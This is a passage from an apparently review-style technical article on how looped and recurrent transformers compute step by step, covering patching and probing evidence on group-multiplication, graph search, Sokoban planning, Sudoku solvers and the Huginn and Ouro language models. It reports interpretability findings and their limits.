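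Patching a position behind the boundary revealed a difference between models that their speed would not show. In the best A5 model, the patched position itself ended up wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, because the model restored the correct value within an iteration. In two S4 models and an S5 model, the error was permanent in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. Most models thus store each result once and don't update it, while the A5 model keeps recomputing it.

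A second experiment copied the states for the whole solved prefix from a run on one word into a run on another. An S4 model kept the copied answers in at least 97 per cent of cases, while the A5 model kept them in 2 per cent and otherwise returned to the answers for the word it was given. A researcher who patched only the A5 model and looked only at its final output might wrongly conclude that it did not use the copied states.

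Patching individual parts of the block showed that information moves between positions almost entirely through the first layer's attention. But knowing where and when a step happens isn't enough to edit it in the weights. Every iteration uses the same weights, so when Zhang and colleagues altered those that seemed important for certain iterations, the damage built up over the whole run.

### Most A5 runs never learn the task

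Only 8 of 22 A5 models trained from scratch learned to multiply long words. The others never got beyond the second position. The speeds and patching results for A5 therefore describe how such a model can solve the task, not what a typical training run produces.

S5 was harder still, and no model learned it under the standard training schedule. Neither S5 nor A5 allows a shortcut, so the difference between them lies in the multiplication table, which has 14,400 entries for S5. The smallest model learned to multiply a single pair in about 500 training steps for S4 and 4,000 for A5, but had not learned it after 40,000 for S5. When Zhang and colleagues trained a wider model first on pairs and then on longer words, all ten runs succeeded.

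A model that has found the method can adapt it to a different number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues took A5 models trained with n iterations and continued training them on the logarithmic schedule. All four runs succeeded, and the speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0. On S4, switching models from the logarithmic schedule to n iterations slowed them from 2.4 to 1.2.

Forcing the model to work serially was less successful. When it received one new item per iteration, it learned parity and handled words four times as long as those in training, but it failed on the group tasks. Grading its answers after every iteration did not help on A5 or S5. The failures seem odd because models that see the whole word from the start settle on the same pace of one item per iteration. Perhaps those models use the earlier iterations to prepare later positions, which they could not do if the items had not arrived.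 Bad luck could also have contributed on A5. If only 8 in 22 runs normally succeed, the chance of four failures in a row is about one in six.

### Why late iterations reveal so little

Researchers often test a loop by skipping an iteration or by comparing what the block does in successive iterations. Zhang and colleagues show why a model can have distinct steps even when skipping an iteration makes no difference.

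If the state reaches a fixed point h* after iteration 8 of 20, then G(h*) = h*, where G is one iteration with the input held fixed. The state therefore stays at h* through iteration 20, and skipping any of the iterations after the eighth leaves the output unchanged. The block's sensitivity to small changes in its input is also the same at each of these iterations, because it depends only on the weights and the state, neither of which changes. Any features a researcher extracts from these states will be identical too.

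One model solves eight-bit parity serially and finishes at iteration 8, while another counts the ones and finishes at iteration 1. Both pass all of these tests from iteration 8 onwards, so only the earlier iterations provide evidence of which algorithm each model ran.

Real models only come close to a fixed point, but a similar argument holds approximately if later iterations shrink small differences. In 64 models trained on parity or on adding one to a binary number, the state changed by less than 1 per cent per iteration over the last third of the run. All 64 were perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Skipping one iteration never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 models with enough solved examples to test. Measures of similarity between iterations were at most weakly related to success on longer inputs.

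The share of a 32-item word that a model solved within its budget was a much better predictor of its accuracy on longer words. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 16 models, splitting each set at its median accuracy on the longer words. The AUROC was 0.94 for S4, 1.00 for A5 and 0.84 for parity. This is partly expected, since a model that can't finish 32 items is unlikely to finish 64. The longer words have lengths of 64 and 128 in the preprint's main text, but 32 and 64 in its appendix. If the appendix is correct, the outcome includes a length that was also used for the prediction.

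The similarity between successive states was useful for the A5 models, where it separated good models from failed ones almost perfectly. The failed models had higher similarity, probably because they had stopped computing. The argument is that comparing converged states can't reveal what happened in the early steps. It doesn't apply to measures that include the early iterations, or to models whose state never settles.

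### Prefix sums on a public benchmark

Zhang and colleagues repeated the parity experiment on a benchmark they had not designed. It comes from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), which trained recurrent networks to compute prefix sums modulo 2, the same task as running parity. With additional iterations, networks trained on shorter strings solved more than 90 per cent of the harder test strings, which were 40 and 44 bits long. This suggested a process that continues with more iterations, but the evidence was final accuracy.

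The looped transformers were trained on strings of up to 32 bits. With as many iterations as bits, they advanced about 1.5 positions per iteration. Two of the four runs got every position right on nearly all 128-bit strings but solved no 256-bit strings. The other two failed completely at 64 bits. With the logarithmic schedule, all runs failed beyond 32 bits. This is expected of a serial method, which would have to advance about 43 positions per iteration to finish a 512-bit string in the 12 iterations allowed.

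Convolutional networks trained on the same data can solve 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a convolution uses only nearby positions, so distant parts of a long string can't interfere, whereas attention covers all earlier positions.

The preprint reports that all four runs with n iterations solved every 32-bit string, which conflicts with the average accuracy of 76 per cent after 32 iterations that it gives elsewhere for what appears to be the same group.

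### Evidence from other groups

The closest thing to a replication is a single run by a separate team. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a two-layer looped block on the eight symmetries of a square, with as many iterations as items. The number of accurate positions grew by about one per iteration, as expected from the iteration budget. But position 2 stayed wrong throughout, and the model never reached the accuracy required to move on to longer sequences, so Zhang and Li excluded the run from their main evidence.

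Their main experiments used untied transformers. On the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, one model gave the exact answer only 25 per cent of the time at later positions, but it almost always identified the right class of four and guessed within it. A solved prefix that counts only exact answers would leave out these positions, although the model had narrowed 12 possibilities to four. The looped run showed no such positions, but one run is not enough to tell whether looped models ever work this way.

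In an ordinary transformer, the solved prefix can't grow with extra computation at test time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that the prefix levels off at a length set by the number of layers, unless the model writes out its intermediate results.

Fewer studies have probed ordinary addition this way. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traces carries in untied models. These models compute each digit's own carry in place, but they settle a carry that runs through several digits only when they write the answer. A looped model could well divide the work similarly, computing local carries in its first iteration and long ones later. The solved prefix would then grow unevenly, depending on how far the carries in a given sum travel.

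In *Rotate the Loop* (2026), Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the speeds reported by Zhang and colleagues. They trained looped models with a two-layer block on words of 128 items, using a random number of iterations up to 32. Their best A5 design gave the correct final product for 81 per cent of words after 16 iterations and 89 per cent after 32, averaged over ten runs. A serial method would have to solve eight positions per iteration to finish in 16 iterations, or four to finish in 32. At 2.5 positions per iteration, it would have reached only position 40 after 16 iterations and would have had to guess the final product.

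The limit of 2.5 therefore can't apply to all looped transformers. It may reflect the small size of Zhang and colleagues' models, since Zemtsov and colleagues used vectors four times as wide. The faster models also learned S5, with up to 81 per cent accuracy after 32 iterations. Their training began with two-item words, which may have helped in the same way as learning the pairs first.

These models might have learned a faster serial method or a scan, which would need only seven doublings for 128 items. Zemtsov and colleagues scored the final position and didn't measure convergence times, so their results are compatible with both. Measuring τmax on words of 32, 64 and 128 items would distinguish the two methods.

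## Search frontiers and plans: graphs, mazes, Sudoku and Sokoban

It is harder to predict what a looped transformer's hidden state should hold after each iteration of a search than when it follows a chain or multiplies a sequence, where the reference algorithm has an obvious next step. A search has branches and dead ends, and different methods explore them in different orders. No published study seems to have decoded a search frontier from a looped transformer iteration by iteration, so the evidence here comes from four related networks.

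| Network | Architecture | What repeats | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-search transformer | Untied transformer with six layers | Nothing | Paths in graphs |
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent convolutional network | Three layers, applied three times before each move | Sokoban |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | Recursive model with two transformer modules | A cycle of calls to both modules | Sudoku, mazes |
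| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | Recursive model with one transformer module | A longer cycle of calls to the one module | Sudoku, mazes |

TRM is almost a looped transformer, since it uses the same weights in every call. DRC(3,3) shares weights across its iterations but has no attention.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained untied transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Each prompt lists a graph's links in random order and names a start and a goal, and the model must output the next node on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of links the model must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In simple random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a model trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches. A six-layer model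 trained on an even mix of lookaheads up to 20 was nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 nodes.

In this model, each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that connect. On the chain 1→2→3→4→5, the first layer could give node 1 the set {1, 2}, node 2 the set {2, 3}, and so on. In the second layer, node 1 adds node 2's set to get {1, 2, 3}, and node 3 likewise gets {3, 4, 5}. In the third layer, node 1 adds node 3's set and has all five nodes. Breadth-first search, which expands a frontier outward from node 1, would need four layers.

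Path merging therefore resembles repeated squaring, but the trained model is less regular. Doubling at every layer would let it reach 32 links ahead by the sixth layer, but the training graphs never required more than 20, so it didn't need to merge the largest sets available and often didn't. A researcher who tracked only how far node 1's set extended might see growth well below doubling and mistake it for a serial search that covers several links per layer. As with repeated squaring, probing for routes from other nodes would avoid this mistake. Each node can also store the nodes that lead to it, so the researcher should probe for both directions.

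### Reconstructing the algorithm one input at a time

Saparov and colleagues identified path merging by finding which attention operations mattered for a given input. They ran the model and recorded its attention weights. In the last layer, they set each weight at the answer position to zero and then to a large value, and marked it as important if the score of the model's answer fell by more than a threshold. They did the same in earlier layers, but also marked a weight as important if it affected one of the important weights in the last layer.

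The researchers next tested what information each important operation used. They replaced one node's number in the prompt with an unused number, or removed the position signal from one token, while keeping the attention weights of earlier layers fixed. If this changed how strongly the two tokens in the operation matched, the operation depended on the altered node or position. Finally, they worked upwards from the first layer and kept only operations that connected to the answer and whose required information had already reached the tokens involved.

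An input counts as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token to the answer position. The researchers tested 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models, but the method did not find it in an untrained model.

That is good evidence that the trained models use path merging, but they may use other methods alongside it. The analysis discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or goal, so it could miss a heuristic that also contributes to the answer. It also requires so many runs of the model for each input that it is impractical for large models.

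Path merging was hard to learn on larger graphs. For eight-layer models, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better. Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible remedy. Since merging is the same operation at every layer, a looped model could in principle learn it once and repeat it.

In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the state never records a route that doesn't exist, because joining two real routes always produces another real route. If a probe found false routes in a trained loop more often than the probe's error rate would explain, the loop would not be running exact repeated squaring.

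### Looking ahead while writing out the search

A transformer can also write out its search, which records most of its progress in the text. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time, backing up at dead ends to try another, until it finds the goal. The model writes down each node it visits, so its hidden state only has to determine the next move.

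They prove that two layers can do this much more efficiently than one. Each link appears in the prompt as a source token followed by a target token. In a dense graph of N nodes, a single attention layer would have to move on the order of N² bits to the answer position. With two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough, because the first layer can copy each link's source into its target token and the second can then select the links that leave the current node.

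The ring models may do similar copying in their first iteration, but the theorem does not show that they need to, because its lower bound grows with the number of links and a 16-node ring has only 16 links.

Additional layers let the model check further ahead before it commits to a branch. A model with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead, which gives 2, 3, 5 and 9 links for three to six layers. Probes on a model built this way should find neighbourhoods that double in radius from layer to layer, while the written trace advances one node at a time.

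Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training with a suitable curriculum can find the two-layer search, and that the learned search works on new graphs. Their learning proof does not cover the longer look-ahead, and their layers have separate weights. A looped model might therefore learn something else.

### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

The most detailed per-iteration evidence on search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC(3,3), a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues, learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

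The network applies its three layers three times before each move. The Sokoban papers call each iteration a tick. Because the layers are convolutional, the hidden state keeps the layout of the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The state also carries over from one move to the next, so a plan can keep developing after the agent starts moving.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of linear probe on this state. For each square, one predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the other the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can also predict "never". The probes were given only the numbers for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the original board. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows,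 the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Unlike the reference states on the ring, these labels come from what the agent later does, including its mistakes, rather than from a textbook solution. A high probe score therefore means the state predicts the agent's behaviour, which is evidence of a plan but does not identify the method that produced it.

To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose as the ticks passed. F1 combines what share of a probe's predictions are right with what share of the real cases it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading because "never" is the right answer for so many squares.

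They also tested whether the plan affects behaviour. In hand-made levels with a short and a long route, they added the probes' direction vectors to the hidden state to try to make the agent choose the long one. This worked for the agent's own route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. It worked for the route of a box in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

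In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on the same architecture at about the same time, using difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the state along the probe's direction changed the agent's move as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked, excluding directions that would obviously trap the box. The same measure gave only 21 per cent for the probe of the agent's own movements, although that probe predicted them fairly well.

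The network can also give itself more ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, most often in the first few moves. The F1 score of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per move during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Forcing the agent to wait for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to delay when its plan isn't ready, which gives it a variable iteration budget.

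### A plan without a search?

Both teams agree that the network has a plan and uses it, but they disagree about how it finds one. Bush and colleagues interpret the sequence of decoded plans as bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. In their examples, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In other examples, the agent starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it.

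Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search, which requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They saw plans change over time but found no competing plans held at once and no mechanism for comparing them. Their probe for the value of each plan was unsuccessful. The time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network probably doesn't search in this sense.

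These negative results are fairly weak. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a network could search with different priorities from those of A*. A failed value probe may mean only that the network represents values in another form. Bush and colleagues' evidence for bidirectional search was also limited, since it consisted mainly of selected examples.

In a later study of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its plan in individual channels, each holding one number for each square of the board. A channel might stand for "push a box right from here". They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. When they erased what these had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while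 doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41 per cent.

The weights that connect these channels show how routes grow. First, the network marks squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then copy each mark to the neighbouring square in the direction of travel, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker connections allow turns, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes would push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

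In one example, two equally short routes connect a box to a target, one down and then right, the other right and then down. Both are visible after the first tick. By the second tick of the next move, the "down" channel dominates at the box's square, partly because its weights are slightly stronger. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism supports the bidirectional interpretation and shows that competing partial plans exist at the same time. It may also explain why the value probe failed, since the network doesn't seem to give each complete plan a score that includes its length. Instead, routes grow only a few squares per tick, so a shorter route usually reaches the box first and suppresses the others. Whether this counts as search depends on whether a race between routes counts as evaluating them. *Path Channels and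 Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the channel values act somewhat like estimates of how good each move is, which would satisfy much of the stricter definition.

The three Sokoban papers share an author, and two share most of their team, so their findings are not fully independent. But the last study found the main components in four more networks trained from different random starts.

It also shows a weakness of probes. Changing the path channels for boxes redirected the agent in 86 per cent of cases, slightly more often than changing the state along the box probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels worked in 53 per cent of cases, and changing the state along the probe's direction worked in 21 per cent. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. If patching along a probe's direction has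 little effect, the model may still use the information, and the direction may have been poorly chosen.

Looped transformers may not grow routes steadily as this network does. Its routes spread from square to square because convolutions mainly use nearby positions, whereas attention has no such limit. Weight sharing doesn't seem essential for this kind of planning. Bush and colleagues report some evidence that a non-recurrent convolutional network plans in Sokoban, and they describe this planning as developing from layer to layer in their conference slides.

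### First answers in the hierarchical and tiny models

HRM and TRM are small models that solve puzzles such as difficult Sudokus and 30 × 30 mazes. Each keeps two hidden states, a high-level one and a low-level one, and updates them in turn. The design does not ensure that the high-level state makes a global plan and the low-level state works out the details, despite their names.

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) decoded answers from both models at the start, after the first reasoning step and at the end. In their examples, the first step already produced much of the final solution. The hidden state changed sharply in the first step on mazes and much less afterwards, while on Sudoku the changes became smaller over several steps.

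A model whose route appears almost at once could still be expanding a frontier, because each reasoning step contains several calls to the transformer modules. On mazes, TRM has three high-level phases with four low-level calls each, so a search could make a lot of progress before the first decoded answer. To detect a frontier, a researcher would have to read the state after every call.

HRM's training also encourages early answers because it compares the output with the complete solution after each step, as with the small models trained to give the final answer after every iteration. Early decoded answers may therefore be partly guesses. A probe trained to read another quantity, such as the maze squares reached from the start or the digits still possible in a cell, would reveal more about the model's method.

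Miyanishi and Morimura used patching to estimate how far a single update reaches. They added noise to the state of one maze square and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one square of it along the route. For TRM's high-level state, 58 per cent stayed that close within a cycle, compared with 2.6 per cent expected by chance. Across cycles, the share fell to 3.9 per cent. The high-level state thus makes local changes that later cycles spread widely, which contradicts the idea that it holds only a global plan.

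This pattern would fit either a search that spreads outwards or a model that first guesses a route and then corrects it locally. The experiment measured how far a disturbance travelled, not what information it carried.

Older recurrent maze solvers are related to the networks trained on prefix sums in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Knutson and colleagues argues that such networks generalise poorly and don't implement correct algorithms.

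### Sudoku answers that get stuck

Sudoku allows a clearer comparison between algorithms. A solver that fills in only digits it can deduce should fill cells correctly one after another and never change them. A backtracking solver should fill some cells, erase them and try again. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's decoded answers matched neither pattern well.

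They followed the model's error over its reasoning steps, which they call segments. Averaged over all test puzzles, the error fell smoothly. On individual puzzles, it dropped quickly to a fairly low level and stayed there for many segments, then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it. An average can hide these sudden drops. Suppose the model solves eight equally difficult puzzles suddenly, one at each of eight segments. The average error falls by an eighth of its starting value per segment, although no single puzzle improves gradually. The average curves for Sokoban plans could hide sudden changes too, but individual Sokoban examples do show routes growing over several ticks.

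Ren and Liu plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and distinguished four kinds of path. In some successful runs, the state reaches the solution within a few segments. In others, it stays at a wrong answer for a long time before jumping to the right one. In some failed runs, the state keeps moving without settling, and in others it settles permanently at a fixed point whose answer is wrong. They conclude that the model tends to settle at the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not that point solves the puzzle.

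The wrong fixed points often look plausible. To measure this, Ren and Liu count repeated digits in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Changing one cell in a correct grid from 7 to 5 puts an extra 5 in its row, column and box, which makes three conflicts. In one example, the number of conflicts rose slightly on the way from the wrong fixed point to the correct solution, then fell to zero. A process that only makes small improvements would get stuck at that wrong fixed point. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimises this count.

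The model is also unreliable on nearly solved puzzles. When just one row or one cell was missing, it reached and kept the correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Sometimes it found the solution and then changed it, and occasionally it failed to fill the only empty cell. Any standard Sudoku algorithm would finish such a puzzle immediately. The original training set contained only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved copies of them removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

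Ren and Liu describe HRM as "guessing" rather than reasoning, partly because it benefits from repeated attempts. Renaming the digits does not change the logic of a Sudoku, yet combining answers from nine renamed versions raised accuracy from 55 to 73 per cent. Combining answers from ten versions of the model, saved at different points in training, instead raised it from 55 to 64 per cent. With both methods and the partly solved puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9 per cent. The model's success on a given puzzle therefore depends heavily on details that should not matter, such as how the digits are named.

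But the model may still make progress before the correct answer suddenly appears. The hidden state might gradually rule out possibilities while the output head shows the same wrong digits, just as the output head usually failed to show the intermediate nodes on the ring. Ren and Liu found that a model started near the correct fixed point reaches the solution in one or two segments, and they take this as a sign that the long wait contributes little. However, a state close to the solution may already contain the results of most of the computation. Probing the hidden state during the wait for the digits that remain possible in each cell would directly test whether the model is making progress.

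Their shorter check on mazes also found wrong fixed points, although less often. In most of the failed mazes, the state was still unstable at the end of the run.

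## Intermediate results in pretrained recurrent-depth language models

Huginn and Ouro were trained to predict the next token of general text, so nobody specified an algorithm for them to run. They might compute an answer, retrieve a memorized one or predict one from similar text, and the method may vary with the question. Researchers therefore use short questions with one obvious intermediate result and look for that result in the hidden state. Huginn has shown little sign of solving simple sums one step at a time. Ouro's hidden state sometimes contains an intermediate concept that affects the answer, but later iterations often recompute the concept instead of building on it.

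### Two readouts of the same layer

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 2,000 questions that combine three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2. To keep the model from writing out its reasoning, they told it to return only the final answer and included four examples in that format. They ran 16 iterations, about half the training average, for an effective depth of 68. Huginn answered 19 per cent of the questions correctly.

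If Huginn solves (9 + 8) * 2 in steps, it should hold 17 before it holds 34. Lu and colleagues looked for such numbers at the last token of the prompt, using the logit lens and the coda lens, which sends the state through Huginn's two coda layers before applying the output head, as the model does after its last iteration.

The table shows the five highest-scoring tokens for one question at iteration 16, after each of the four layers in the recurrent block. Some of the tokens are fragments of words.

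| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across 100 questions, nearly all the top tokens at the fourth layer were numbers with the coda lens, but almost none were with the logit lens. At the first two layers, the logit lens often produced numbers, while the coda lens almost never did.

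Training explains part of this. The coda receives only the fourth layer's output, so it isn't trained to process the first layer's. The output head receives only the coda's output, so the fourth layer doesn't have to produce anything the head can decode. Lu and colleagues also point out that the fourth layer serves two purposes, because its output goes either to the coda or back to the first layer for another iteration. It is less clear why the head can decode the outputs of the first three layers.

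The disagreement also seems to depend on the text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn on conversational prompts. The probability of the correct next token was low at every layer of the block but highest at the fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the results on arithmetic. A researcher should therefore check each lens on each layer, and on the kind of text being studied, before drawing conclusions from a missing number.

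### Tracing 67 correct answers

To follow the calculation over time, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits (6 and 7 for 2 * 3 + 1). After each iteration, they recorded each digit's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, where rank 1 is the highest-scoring token. They used the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens.

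In a step-by-step calculation, the intermediate result, 6, should move up the ranking before the final result, 7. Instead, both moved up quickly in the first few iterations, with the final result generally ranked higher. Around iteration 6, their order reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not investigate this.

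These curves are hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues compared the two digits with the word "the", which stayed low in the ranking. All four examples in the prompt had single-digit answers, which would tend to raise the rank of any digit, so the 6 might have moved up only because it is a digit. Comparing it with digits that play no part in the question, such as 5 or 9, would show whether the model ranks the intermediate result above other digits.

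Lu and colleagues also tested whether more iterations could replace written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with four iterations to 4.9 per cent with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written reasoning, its accuracy was much higher, at 24.9 or 38.1 per cent depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format.

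### What the Huginn results leave open

Lu and colleagues trained no probes and patched no states, so they could not rule out an intermediate result in a form that neither lens can read. The result could also be stored at another token. In (5 + 1) + 1, the model could compute 6 at the closing bracket, then retrieve it at the last token and add 1, without ever ranking 6 highly at the last token. The model that followed chains of stored facts also kept its intermediate entities at other tokens.

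The calculation may also be too fast for this kind of tracing. Huginn receives the embedded input again at every iteration, and Wang and Reid replaced this input partway through a run with the embedded input of a prompt that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came late in the 16 iterations. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four. If Huginn solves a one-digit sum as quickly, both steps may fit into two or three iterations, or into different layers of the same one. Average ranks taken once per iteration could then easily fail to show which step came first.

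Some of the 67 correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since the model was wrong on four questions out of five and a random digit is right one time in ten. Averaging lucky guesses with answers the model calculated would weaken any sign of an intermediate step.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little. Lu and colleagues used only lenses, which showed the walk in few of the ring models. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of iterations and received gradients only through the last eight.

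### Answers decoded from Ouro after each iteration

Ouro's intermediate states are easier to read because its developers trained the output head on the state at the end of every iteration. Zhu and colleagues used this to test whether later iterations change the model's decisions. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, many of them ambiguous, and had it decide whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing.

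The answer after iteration 2 matched the answer after iteration 3 for 55.1 per cent of pairs, and the answer after iteration 4 for only 36.1 per cent. Linear probes on an iteration's later layers could predict that iteration's answer well, but a probe on the last layer of the previous iteration could not do so reliably. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each iteration performs new computation and can revise a provisional answer, whereas a model that had already determined its answer would give the same one throughout.

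The agreement of only 36.1 per cent shows that the answers change, but two fair coin tosses would agree half the time, so the yes-or-no answers differ systematically. The model may simply answer yes less often in later iterations. If it answered yes to 80 per cent of pairs after iteration 2 and to 20 per cent after iteration 4, and the two sets of answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 32 per cent of the time. The share of yes answers at each iteration would show how much of the change is a general shift and how much is specific to particular pairs.

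Even if the model really did reconsider its predictions, that would not show that it works in steps. Zhu and colleagues note that their training does not guarantee that each additional iteration improves the prediction.

Ouro's predictions change much less between iterations on ordinary text. Wang and Reid found that the larger version's top prediction after iteration 3 matched its final one for 92 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia articles.

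### From a boot to Italy

Wang and Reid looked for intermediate concepts with a newer readout, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at one layer affects the state at a later target layer. Averaged over many texts, these effects form a matrix

J = E[∂h(target) / ∂h(source)],

where h is the hidden state. Multiplying a state by J estimates what it contributes to the target layer, and the output head can then turn the result into words. The lens needs no labels, unlike a trained probe. Unlike the logit lens, it also allows for the fact that the layers in between will transform the state.

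Wang and Reid used 1,000 Wikipedia passages to compute these matrices for the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, Huginn with 16 iterations, and Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary language model with 64 layers. With Ouro's final output as the target, the lens showed little but punctuation for the first three iterations. They therefore made a separate lens for each iteration, with the end of that iteration as its target, and the concepts they were looking for then appeared from iteration 2.

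One prompt begins "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", so the model first has to identify Italy. In the middle layers of Ouro's first iteration, the lens showed words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second, third and fourth iterations, it showed "Italy", which is not in the prompt. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top word at the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second iteration, but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

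The boot prompt looks most like an algorithm, with a description in one iteration and the country it refers to in the next. The sum looks more like gradual refinement, since "eighty" is part of the answer 85 rather than an intermediate result. But each is only one prompt, and Wang and Reid don't report the currency appearing in an iteration after Italy.

In a second version of the riddle, which asked about the currency before 2002, Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". The number of places where the lens found "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the iterations. The number for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, fell from a peak of 259 in the second iteration to 188. The rise of "Italy" is not clear evidence of an intermediate step here, because the answer contains the word "Italian". Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro", and the lens hardly found "Italy" in it.

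Wang and Reid tested whether such concepts affect the answer in a larger experiment of 192 trials. In each trial, they replaced the part of the hidden state that represented one concept with the part for another, then checked whether the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept. For example, if they replaced the part for Italy with the part for Japan, the model should answer a question about the country's capital with Tokyo. The table shows how often this worked.

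| Model and where the concept changed | Answer fitted the new concept |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro, iterations 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro, iteration 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn, last few iterations | 13% |

Ouro thus uses intermediate concepts about as often as a much larger ordinary model does, and looping does not seem necessary for using them. Huginn's low score is partly due to its limited ability, because it answered only 44 per cent of these questions correctly without any change.

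Wang and Reid also changed the concept in iteration 2 alone. In the cases where this failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that iteration, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to rank 1. The later iterations still had access to the original prompt and had recomputed the original concept. Ouro seems to return to the question at each iteration, so it can undo a change to an earlier result, whereas the textbook algorithm for a chain of links continues from whatever node it currently holds.

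Huginn also depends on its input throughout. With the input repeated at every iteration, the lens decoded "Tokyo" from iteration 2 or 3 until the end for the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". When Wang and Reid removed the repeated input from iteration 8 onwards, the median rank of the answer on their test prompts worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing the answer from the input, and its state alone preserves the answer only briefly.

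The lens measures influence on the states that produce the next token, so it cannot detect information, such as a partial result, that the model holds but is not yet using. It also finds only concepts that a single token can express.

### One deep network or a repeated program

Wang and Reid also used the matrices to ask whether a looped model acts like one deep network or like a program that runs several times. They measured how similar two matrices are on a scale where 1 means identical apart from size and 0 means unrelated.

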